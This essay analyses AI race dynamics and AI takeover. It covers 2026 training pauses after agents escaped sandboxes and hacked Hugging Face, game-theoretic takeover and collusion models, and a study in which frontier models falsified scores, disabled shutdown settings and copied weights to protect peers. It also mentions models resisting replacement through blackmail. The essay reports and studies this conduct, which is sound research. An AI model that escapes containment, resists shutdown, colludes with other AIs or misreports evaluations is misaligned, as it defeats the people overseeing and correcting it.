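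OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on August 18, gives two reasons for the first pause. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that Fortune (2026) could not name. Early evidence also suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

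For two weeks, OpenAI stopped *reinforcement learning*, the trial-and-error stage of training, on the models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, while smaller runs continued. Engineers used the time to separate risky jobs from the internet and extend monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to halt the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

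OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A developer that adds such monitoring after a warning keeps spending money on it after training restarts, an expense that a rival can avoid by skipping the monitoring.

The delay to the product was short. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level. It released the model two days later (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), 16 days after announcing its pause.

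According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic had also stopped some training for several weeks that summer. It suspended higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. Most of the training had resumed by the time Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* appeared on August 31. Some high-risk environments were still suspended until they could be reviewed manually, and others until Anthropic deployed an updated detector, which it planned to do soon.

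Press accounts differ on the suspension of outside tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* says that Anthropic was lifting it, whereas Gizmodo found no date in the post for lifting it.

Both leading developers therefore held back in the same summer, so each lost less ground to the other than if it had held back alone. But they probably weren't responding to each other. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on August 18, and Anthropic disclosed its own pause on August 31, after most of its training had restarted. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms depends on each firm learning quickly that the other has stopped. Here the public learned weeks late, though the companies may have privately known more. A simpler explanation is that both paused because their agents had misbehaved in similar ways at about the same time.

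### Were the pauses long enough?

On September 20, about a month after OpenAI described its new controls, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models. The Associated Press also linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that these agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and resumed training on October 1.

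The August pause evidently left serious weaknesses unfixed. A longer pause might have revealed them, since the September exercise revealed several in 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its safeguards in use, but the two organisations had not verified this.

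The September pause also helped people outside OpenAI. During the tests, the company found a way to attack Brotli, a widely used web data-compression tool, and Brotli's maintainers released updated versions. A pause by one developer can therefore slightly reduce other people's risk if the developer shares what it learns. Sharing a flaw in public software is easier than sharing a commercially valuable training method.

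OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on September 28 that the company had shelved the October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By November the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The rankings measure that model's capability, so they don't show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

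These cases show that developers can stop even under close competition. OpenAI interrupted training twice within about three months, and in late November its best model and Anthropic's still had about the same score on Epoch's index. Rivals' releases during the pauses are weak evidence about how careful those rivals were, because they had trained the models earlier. But no known pause lasted longer than several weeks, and most followed actual misconduct by agents rather than a faint warning that might have proved harmless.

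In at least one earlier case, OpenAI found new safety problems while training another unreleased model and halted the run until it had new safeguards, according to 董's *OpenAI押注Astra*, an article relaying a report by *TIME*. Under the margin-for-safety argument, rivalry should discourage such halts. Altman told *TIME* that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum.

More time helps only if a developer knows it has something to investigate. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. Even a developer with a two-year lead might not use any of that time to investigate if its tests showed no problems.

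### Asking everyone to slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly and linked this appeal to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody had a good use for the time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little from them about stopping such behaviour. He wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk.

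He gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents would try. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could take control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. He argued that coordination would give developers time to stop and fix problems "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead. This is a clear admission in support of the margin-for-safety argument, because he heads a company that would have to give up that advantage if it slowed down alone. He also acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination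 are legally difficult and need government support.

Sam Altman replied that he agreed with pacing frontier development and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither he nor Elon Musk, who wrote "Dario is right", endorsed the whole plan. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and cited Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

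Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them could reduce misuse by outsiders but would do much less about misaligned systems, which can cause harm before a public release. OpenAI's research model reached the internet during training, and its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

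Zuckerberg's position relies on each company judging for itself when to delay. That may work for faults serious enough to embarrass a company, and Meta's delay is another example of restraint under competition. But it doesn't get all the companies to spend the same year on alignment work, and a company that took the year alone would fall behind the frontier.

### What experts expected

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of the experts completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only those within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

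One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, which put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. If companies and governments added no further safeguards, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 (95% interval 12.0% to 21.6%). With practical and affordable countermeasures, they put the chance at 7%.

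That is a fall of almost three fifths. For dangerous capabilities, the chance fell from 21.5% to 12%, a little over two fifths. The experts may therefore think that governments and companies can reduce the risk from the race more easily than the risk from the technology. But the survey did not define the countermeasures, so the experts may have had different ones in mind.

The figures are judgments by specialists in AI risk, some of whom volunteered, rather than by forecasters with a record of accuracy. "Catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of an irreversible takeover. The experts were not asked whether risk rises with the number of developers. They were about equally worried about the concentration of power and wealth, rating its severity at 3.47 and its chance of catastrophe at 18.0%, so their answers don't show a preference for fewer developers.

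### The missing comparison

Nobody can tell from these pauses how much rivalry shortened them, because nobody can observe what the developers would have done without rivals. Without Anthropic and other competitors, OpenAI might have paused for six months in August 2026 instead of two weeks. It might also not have paused at all, since worried customers would have had no competitor to switch to.

A sole developer would still have investors who wanted a return, though they might be more patient because it couldn't lose customers to a rival. Quartz describes a January 2026 essay in which Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap". Anthropic has filed draft papers for a possible stock-market listing, and Musk's company raised $20 billion in one round to speed up its work.

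Governments can also push developers to move faster. In the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead, and he supports limits on selling advanced chips to China.

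If all the American developers merged, their nearest rivals would probably be Chinese companies such as Moonshot. The merged developer would start four to seven months ahead of those companies' open-weight models, depending on the test, and might extend that lead by pooling its chips. If it didn't extend the lead, it could still pause for much longer than OpenAI ever did in 2026 without being overtaken, but not for the year or two that Amodei wants.

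## Could rival AI systems stop one of them from taking over?

A developer may never notice that its system is misaligned, or may run out of time to fix it. The outcome could then depend on *q*, the chance that the system achieves its goals despite opposition from an equally strong aligned rival.

People who expect a low *q* usually have a balance of power in mind. A system can't gain irreversible control while others of similar ability are free to oppose it, so it must first disable them or win them over. Doing either takes time and computing power and gives people more chances to notice. If the attempt fails, the system's developer will probably shut it down. A system that expects to fail is therefore better off continuing its work and keeping the influence it has.

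In 1988, the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that AI systems could control other AI systems as institutions control one another. *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from the technology nonprofit Foresight Institute, quotes him and takes as its model the US Constitution, which set institutions against each other so that citizens wouldn't have to trust any one of them. A system that is a small player among many also has an interest in keeping the rules that let it trade with the rest. But that interest weakens as the system grows, and one that could take over alone might not need the rules.

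Having more rivals can deter even a strong AI system from attempting a takeover. Suppose the system values total victory at 1, failure at 0 and coexistence at 0.6, so it attacks only if its chance of total victory is above 60%. If it has an independent 80% chance of beating each rival, its chance of total victory is 80% against one rival, 64% against two and 51% against three. It would therefore attack if it had one or two rivals, but not if it had three. However, if all the rivals ran software with the same flaw, it might beat them all at once, and its chance would stay near 80% however many there were.

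### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model to estimate whether one system would eliminate the rest. It has two systems, a leader that attacks and a follower that defends, and four lengths of time:

- *Takeoff time* runs from a system's creation until it acts on its own and is able to plan an attack or a defense.
- *Lag* is how much later the follower's takeoff begins.
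- *Attack time* is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- *Defense time* is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defense.

An attack permanently disables a rival that hasn't completed its defense, and fails against one that has. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The follower is safe after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defense time. Both takeoffs last equally long, so they cancel out, and the leader wins if

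attack time < lag + defense time

The follower must defend faster than the leader attacks to make up for its late start. A slow takeoff doesn't help it, which seems to contradict Bostrom's view that a slow transition leaves room for several systems. The apparent contradiction comes partly from the assumption that attacks are all-or-nothing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the speed and shape of takeoff could matter if the chance of winning depended on how capable each system was.

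Nobody knows these lengths of time, so the model can also take a range for each. The paper gives two examples with normally distributed times, which could be measured in days.

| Average lag | Average attack time | Average defense time | Lag + defense | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 63 | almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | 18 | about 0.3% |

In the first example, the leader finishes its attack long before the follower completes takeoff. In the second, the follower's defense is ready an average of 12 days before the attack. The standard deviations are 3 days for the lag, 3 for the attack and 1 for the defense, so the standard deviation of the follower's margin is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4 days. The leader wins only if that margin falls more than 2.7 standard deviations below its average.

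More developers can shorten the lag between the first system and the second. Suppose each developer's system arrives at a random time in the same year, an attack takes 30 days and a defense takes 3, so the second system survives if it arrives within 27 days of the first. The chance that it does is 14% with two developers, 21% with three, 32% with five and 54% with ten.

But no number of rivals helps in this model if defense takes longer than attack. If an attack takes three days and a defense takes six, the leader wins even against a follower that arrived at the same moment. More rivals could still help if they slowed the attack. An attacker that had to plan separately for each of ten targets would give the last ones time to prepare, but one that found a flaw in software they all used would not.

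Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also imagine someone who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defenses to take days. The probabilities they assign to this person imply that the leader wins at least 92% of the time. The lag between publicly released models is now much shorter, and the top two are about level. If the unreleased models are equally close, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether attack or defense is faster.

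Scarce computing power can also help the follower. If an attack takes 100 units of time, defense takes 50 and the follower lags by 51, the leader just wins, because its attack finishes at 100 and the follower's defense at 101. If scarcity makes attack and defense each take 50% longer but leaves the lag unchanged, the follower is safe at 126, before the attack finishes at 150.

### What the model leaves out

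The simple model fixes the roles and assumes that both systems know which is ahead and that each attacks or defends as soon as it can. It has one round, and the two systems can't bargain.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that a leading system that weighs the likely results of an attack will attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. Lost trade could be such a penalty, and it may be larger when more systems can impose sanctions. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend, because a faster rival may already be preparing to strike. They therefore suggest keeping systems uncertain about one another's abilities. This could conflict with attempts to slow the race, because companies can coordinate their pace more easily when they can see what their rivals are doing.

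A greater limitation is that the 99.7% chance of survival applies to the two AI systems, not to people. The follower might defend itself by copying itself to secure data centres and repairing its own software while people have no protection at all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that their model doesn't naturally describe a conflict between AIs and humans, which they expect would look more like a conventional war.

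A short lag also protects the second system whether or not it is aligned. If each of two independent lineages has a 20% chance of being misaligned, there is a 16% chance that only the leader is misaligned, and fast defenses would then protect a possible ally of humanity. There is an equal chance that only the follower is misaligned, in which case they would protect a possible enemy. An aligned follower might also need more time than a misaligned one if its safeguards slowed it down.

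Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that adding more AGI projects may not, on balance, make people safer. More projects would make it harder for humanity to decide never to build AGI, and harder to detect and disable dangerous systems.

### Is it easier to attack or to defend?

The *offense-defense balance* is how much effort an attack takes compared with defending against it. It probably differs between kinds of attack, so a single answer for all of them would be misleading.

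In cybersecurity, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. If that chance is 1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one flaw the defender missed. If it is 50%, the attacker almost certainly succeeds. But if it is 99.9%, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 10%, because the defender has probably missed none. Stronger AI on both sides could therefore favor attackers for some years and defenders later.

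The events of 2026 suggest that attackers still find plenty of flaws to exploit. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in September, agents that OpenAI had assigned to test its own restricted environments escaped from them. But the September test also helped defenders, because OpenAI and the maintainers of Brotli repaired the flaws it revealed. Defenders can use their own AI to find and fix flaws before they are exploited, as long as people install the patches.

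Defenders with access to frontier models also have a head start over attackers limited to open-weight models, which trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity. They have no head start over a misaligned frontier system, which might have found flaws it never reported. A frontier model from another lineage could look for those flaws, though it might miss the same ones if the two models had similar blind spots.

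The argument about biology relies on forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has one ending in which misaligned AIs kill most people with engineered diseases in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the scenario lets the attackers' technology advance much further than everyone else's. He argues that a world that had cured cancer and aging by January 2029 should have good defenses by the middle of 2030. He imagines a wearable device that prints and injects medicines as soon as it detects an infection or a poison. New manufacturing methods would let people make such things locally, without global supply chains.

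This is a fair test of the scenario's consistency, but a civilisation that can invent a device may still take years to give it to eight billion people, and the attacker can choose to strike before then. If the misaligned system also designed the devices, it could use them to attack, so an AI from a different lineage would need to design or check them. Buterin concedes that his biological arguments don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or *mirror life*, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, which immune systems might not recognise. But an attacker has to prepare in secret, while defenders can work openly and share what they learn.

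An AI system would usually need longer to win political power than to take over a computer network. Elections come years apart, and the system would need a great deal of money to buy up the world's chips or hire away its rivals' staff. If its lead lasts only weeks or months, rivals will probably catch up first. But persuading a few presidents and chief executives could be much quicker. Buterin hopes people will have strong AI of their own to help them see through manipulation, which again requires an AI that the manipulator doesn't control.

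A government also has to know whom to resist. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials who had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They said one of their main needs was to establish who was behind the attack, since the international response depended on it. A rival lineage could help trace such an attack, but its developer might gain from blaming a competitor, and other governments would have to decide whether to believe it.

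Good defenses in one domain don't necessarily make up for weak ones in another. A secure computer network can't cure an engineered disease, although it might keep a misaligned system out of the laboratories needed to make one. A critic could also object that defenses against the three obvious methods of attack are weak evidence of safety, because a misaligned superintelligent system would choose its own method and might find a fourth.

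Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, found that a shift from offense toward defense does not always benefit two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. As offense gains ground they do worse, but beyond some point they do better again, so they do worst at an intermediate balance. If AI systems behaved the same way, a modest improvement in defenses could leave them worse off than no improvement. The result concerns the states' own welfare, though, and people living among rival AIs might fare differently.

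### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave a more general reason to think that aligned systems could compete with misaligned ones. The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, where two players take turns placing stones and an extra stone never hurts the player who has it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could place a stone anywhere and then follow that same strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

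Christiano assumes, roughly, that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence over the future, people with similar resources and an aligned AI could use a similar strategy to gain a similar amount. They could build up money and computing power as the misaligned AI would, and decide later what to do with their influence.

If that holds, a misaligned system keeps about the share of power it started with. Adding equally strong, independent lineages doesn't change the expected share held by aligned systems, but it makes misaligned systems less likely to hold everything. People who would accept a third or two thirds of the future to reduce the chance of losing all of it should therefore prefer three lineages to one, while people who care only about the expected share should be indifferent.

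The assumption can fail in several ways, most obviously because humans need food, clean air and working hospitals, and a misaligned AI doesn't. It could threaten to poison the air, and people couldn't copy that threat without endangering themselves. The Hex proof also depends on one player's gain being the other's loss. That condition doesn't hold when both sides can ruin the world, and the side that cares less about the damage has an advantage.

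People may also be unwilling to do what winning requires. A misaligned AI could devote everything to its long-term position, while people spend much of what they have on living well now. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss of influence for those who care less about the long term, but critics reply that the loss could still be large.

An AI that defers to people may also have to go along with their mistakes. Its users might reject a strategy because they couldn't understand it, or hand their resources to a system that only appeared trustworthy. Christiano replies that an aligned AI should follow the preferences people would have on reflection, including their wish to stay in control and be well informed. This makes the AI more competitive, but its users then have more difficulty checking whether it is doing what they want or only claiming to.

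### When could rivals contain a rogue system?

One misaligned AI system need not cause a disaster if there are enough aligned ones and attacking is not much easier than defending. Human societies similarly keep criminals in check because most people cooperate against them. But a flaw shared by several model families could make many AI systems misaligned at once, while large parts of a human population rarely turn to crime so suddenly.

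For rivals to stop a rogue system, they must also respond before it pulls too far ahead. Whether they can depends on how its lead compares with the time it needs to double its own capability. With a six-week lead, it would be about 1.4 times as capable as the runner-up if its capability doubled every three months, and 64 times as capable if it doubled every week. Developers currently need months to train a successor, which points to the lower figure, but a system might be able to improve its tools or learn new skills without a full training run.

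The shape of the growth matters as well as the speed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. Suppose the leading system's capability is proportional to 1 divided by the number of months left until a date when it would become infinite, and a second system follows the same path three months behind. The leader is 1.25 times as capable as the second system a year before that date, and four times as capable a month before it. In Buterin's worst case, a single discovery lets its finder jump ahead and make all the other discoveries before anyone else.

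Rivals that are each weaker than the leading system can still contain it by combining. In strategy games with several human players, a player who gets too far ahead usually faces an alliance of the others, because they can all see that a growing lead will end in their defeat. A system 1.4 times as strong as each of two rivals is weaker than both together, but one 64 times as strong as each rival would overpower any alliance that today's number of rivals could form. A third and fourth lineage could therefore add protection that a second doesn't, so long as they are close to the frontier and their makers quickly agree which system is the threat.

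*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a LessWrong post, considers superintelligences that obey their owners. It suggests that people might survive a handful of them controlled by a few governments, but doesn't suggest the same for large numbers. Where attack is easier than defense, each additional owner adds someone who might strike first, so containment may need several systems but not very many.

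### Reasons to strike early

Misaligned AI systems with different goals threaten one another as well as people. If each wants all the world's resources for its own purposes, only one can get them. Some people therefore expect AIs to fight one another, and an attack to become more urgent as more rivals arrive.

A simple game shows why. Let *P* be a system's chance of defeating humanity if it attacks now, and let *N* be the number of equally strong AIs, itself included, that would then fight over what is left. Its chance of final victory is

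*P*/*N*

Suppose *P* starts at 1% and doubles every year, while *N* starts at 1 and grows by half every year. The system does better by waiting. After about six and a half years, *P* reaches 100%, there are about 15 rivals, and the system's chance of success has risen to nearly 7%. Its best choice is then to attack at once, since further waiting only adds rivals. If the growth rates are swapped, its chance falls from 1% today to 0.75% next year, so its best choice is to attack immediately, although it will almost certainly fail.

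A weak, slowly improving system is therefore more likely to attack early than a strong one. Failed attacks could help people by warning them before any system was ready to win. But if there were twenty independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 18%. A system in a hurry would also prefer a quick plan to a reliable one. It might even stage a smaller disaster and frame a rival for it, so that frightened governments would stop developers from building more competitors.

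A model's rivals can include its own developer's next model. If the new version had slightly different goals, the old one would have a reason to act before it was replaced. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, some models resisted replacement even by a model that shared their goals. Some of the pressure on models to act early could therefore exist even with a single developer, although that developer would at least know when each replacement was due.

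This contradicts Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who expect additional rivals to make systems defend rather than attack. The conclusions differ because the models make different assumptions about how long a defense lasts. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a completed defense protects a system permanently, so the system can safely wait. In the battle royale, no defense lasts, and a system that waits only falls behind. More lineages should therefore reduce conflict if secure software and well-guarded data centres can keep a system safe from its rivals for years, but could increase it if they can't.

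People could also strike first. Foresight Institute warns that a government that believed a rival's AI was about to take over the world would have reason to attack before it could, even if the takeover were actually impossible. A world with several nuclear powers might not survive one such mistake. A sudden takeover is less believable when rivals are equally strong, so equal strength may reduce this danger, unless each government fears that the others are about to pull ahead.

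A contest for control among several AI systems offers one reason for hope. As any system comes close to winning, all the others gain by stopping it, and some might help people do so. But they would act for their own survival, so they would have no reason to intervene against a plan that hurt people and left rival systems alone.

Even a successful intervention could seriously harm the people caught in it. Systems trying to disable one another might cut off the electricity that both run on, or release a disease to kill the staff of a rival's laboratory. Some of the ways humans could intervene are little better. Michael Vermeer, of the policy research organisation RAND, examined three ways for the United States to counter a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. It could disable electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shut down the global internet, or send specialised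 AI tools against the rogue system. Only the last could leave hospitals, banks and food deliveries working more or less normally, and it would require tools that the rogue system couldn't subvert or defeat.

### Peace between misaligned systems

Rival systems might also avoid a war by dividing the world between them. Suppose two equally strong systems expect a war to destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. Each would get 40% on average by fighting, so both would do better by splitting it evenly without a war. Humans would have a weak position in such a bargain if they couldn't threaten either side, since anything left to them would come out of the systems' shares.

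Agreements like this can still fail. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that states may fight when they have private information and reasons to lie about it, or when they can't trust one another to keep a bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions would hold between AIs. If the leader's advantage grows over time, any concession from the follower strengthens the leader, which still gains by attacking later.

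The battle-royale argument makes the same point with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two systems get 50 points each if both wait and 20 each if both strike. If only one strikes, it gets 51 and the other gets 10. Each system scores higher by striking, whatever the other does, so both strike and get 20. But in this example, a system gains only one point by striking a waiting rival. With a two-point penalty for doing so, neither would gain by breaking the peace.

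The systems might be able to build such an enforcer themselves. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AIs of an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, jointly design a new AI called Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce their treaty regardless of later orders. The public sees this as a peace agreement. In the ending where people die, having two separate lines of frontier AI protects them no better than having one. Real systems might not be able to inspect a jointly built AI well enough to trust it, but if they could, their mistrust of each other would no longer protect people.

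In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion of Buterin's essay, a commenter challenged him to write his own version of the scenario, running to 2035. It would have to show the two misaligned AIs failing to take over even though they had persuaded corporate and political leaders to trust them, or explain why the AIs couldn't win that trust. The commenter predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who built the tools meant to resist Consensus-1's persuasion. A third lineage outside the treaty could supply them if it were close enough to the frontier and the two parties hadn't already offered it a share.

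## Would AI systems report one another or protect one another?

A third lineage could wreck a treaty like Consensus-1 just by telling people about it. Reporting could also expose smaller misconduct. If one company's model reviews code that another company's model wrote and finds a hidden way in for attackers, it only has to report what it found. But it may miss the problem, since models often miss the same mistakes, or it may notice and keep quiet. Keeping quiet could be a form of *collusion*, in which AI systems cooperate with one another against the interests of the people they serve.

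### Can many systems keep a secret?

In a 2022 essay, *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, Drexler returned to his idea of AI systems controlling one another. He argued that collusion among many diverse systems is fragile because nearly every system that could reveal it has to stay silent. People can make this silence hard to arrange by choosing systems with different designs, training and tasks, limiting what the systems tell one another or remember, and rewarding any system that finds a fault in another's work.

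An invented example shows when a pact would hold. Suppose *k* misaligned systems could seize something worth 100 and split it equally. Any of them could instead report the plan for a reward worth 15, and each is 90% sure of every other member's silence. Staying silent is then worth

(100/*k*) × 0.9^(*k* − 1)

That comes to 45 with two members, 18 with four and 13 with five, so with five members each would rather report. More lineages make agreement harder here because each member gets a smaller share and depends on more partners. But if people could offer a reward worth only 1, the pact would hold with up to 17 members. The example also assumes that every system would report for a large enough reward. An aligned system would report the plan without one, so a secret pact is safe from being reported only if every lineage able to notice it is misaligned.

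Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that very capable AI systems wouldn't need to trust one another, because they could reason about one another's code well enough to verify promises. If one system designed a machine and another checked the design on humans' behalf, the designer could commit to sharing its gains with any checker that approved the design, even if the two had quite different goals. Humans can't verify such promises, so Yudkowsky expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

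In the example, verified promises would raise the 90% to nearly 100%. Silence would then be worth 20 to each of five members, and their pact would hold. Yudkowsky would presumably add that people can't offer much compared with a share of the universe. But he assumes that systems can verify one another's promises, which no present system can do. Developers can't read a model's goals from its weights, and companies keep their weights secret from rivals, so a system may have little to examine when it deals with one from another lineage. Two copies of one model have a much easier task, since each already knows roughly how the other will behave.

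Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the research funder Open Philanthropy, takes a position between these two in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He hopes that AIs can supervise one another if developers train them with different incentives. Developers might reward one model for answers that people rate highly, and its auditor for showing that a highly rated answer is misleading. Or they could reward each of several systems only for finding and patching security flaws that the others missed. A system that saved a flaw for later use would risk losing its reward to another system that reported it.

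Karnofsky also describes how this could fail. An auditor with its own goals might do best by not warning people about the most important problems. He would therefore use systems that differ enough to make coordination difficult, including some that are less capable and so less dangerous. People might also be unable to judge a dispute between AIs, and he compares them to an eight-year-old listening to one adult accuse another of deceiving the child. He accepts that AIs might eventually coordinate so well that using one to supervise another becomes hopeless.

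One developer could build much of this alone by giving its models different limits and rewards. A second lineage adds something only if it differs from the first in ways the first developer couldn't easily arrange, such as having different owners and a different training history.

### Models that spared a peer

Researchers had little evidence on this until recently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) called collusion among advanced agents "a highly under-explored area" and noted that developers test their systems in isolation. The best-known experiment since then is *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They tested eight models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek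 V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7.

Each model worked as an agent at an invented company, on a routine task that would lead to another agent's shutdown or deletion if the model did it properly. The supplement to the group's follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes six such tasks:

- writing a financial report in which the peer deserves the lowest grade, which triggers shutdown
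- scoring the peer's answers against a pass mark that they don't reach
- doing the same scoring with access to the setting that controls shutdowns
- doing the scoring with orders to shut down a failing peer, when the company either is or isn't watching
- moving recent files off a server that also holds the peer's older weights
- deleting files from such a server

Nobody told the models to protect the peer. In the main version, a model read a memory file about 47 rounds of games in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. The file gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, depending on the condition.

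To separate protection from ordinary leniency, the researchers took the rate at which a model inflated scores and subtracted the same model's rate when no shutdown was at stake. To measure pretended obedience, they compared what a model did when it believed the company was watching with what it did otherwise. They simply counted how often models disabled the shutdown setting or moved weights.

All eight models protected peers in some way. The table gives rates from the study's first version, which appeared in March 2026 and covered seven models. The 99.7% and the Gemini 3 Pro figures come from *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). The rest come from *When AI Models Quietly Protect Each Other From Shutdown* (2026), an episode of the podcast AI Papers: A Deep Dive. Those figures are less certain because an Anthropic model wrote the podcast's script.

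| Model | Behaviour | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer | 99.7% | about 15% for an uncooperative peer |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Moved a peer's weights to safety | up to 97% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Disabled its own shutdown, knowing of a peer | 31% | 1% with no peer |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Moved its own weights, knowing of a peer | over 10% | 4% with no peer |
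| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Openly refused to shut a peer down | up to 61% | – |

Every model gave some protection even to peers it recognised as uncooperative. Loyalty should have disappeared with these peers, so some of the behaviour must have another cause, perhaps a general reluctance to delete an AI. But in Gemini 3 Flash's case the relationship clearly mattered much more, since its protection rate fell from nearly 100% to about 15% when the peer was uncooperative.

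The models also differed in whether they hid what they did. The Gemini models mostly acted covertly, for example by inventing technical reasons to mark wrong answers as right. Claude Haiku 4.5 told the user that the shutdown was unethical and that its peer deserved an appeal. A company can work around an open refusal because it knows the check hasn't been done, but if the score is falsified, it will believe the peer passed.

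### Did the peers belong to a rival lineage?

By default, the experiments paired each model with another from the same company. A Gemini model dealt with "Gemini Agent 2", and a Claude model with another Claude. The main results therefore concern how models judge others from their own lineage. A second company's model might be a better judge because it comes from a different lineage.

Potter and Song's group also varied the peer's name. A Gemini model dealt with a peer called Claude, Llama or the invented "Alpha", and Claude Haiku 4.5 dealt with one called Gemini, Llama or Alpha. According to AI Papers: A Deep Dive, the models protected peers with invented names too. If so, a model can protect another agent without recognising it as part of its own model family.

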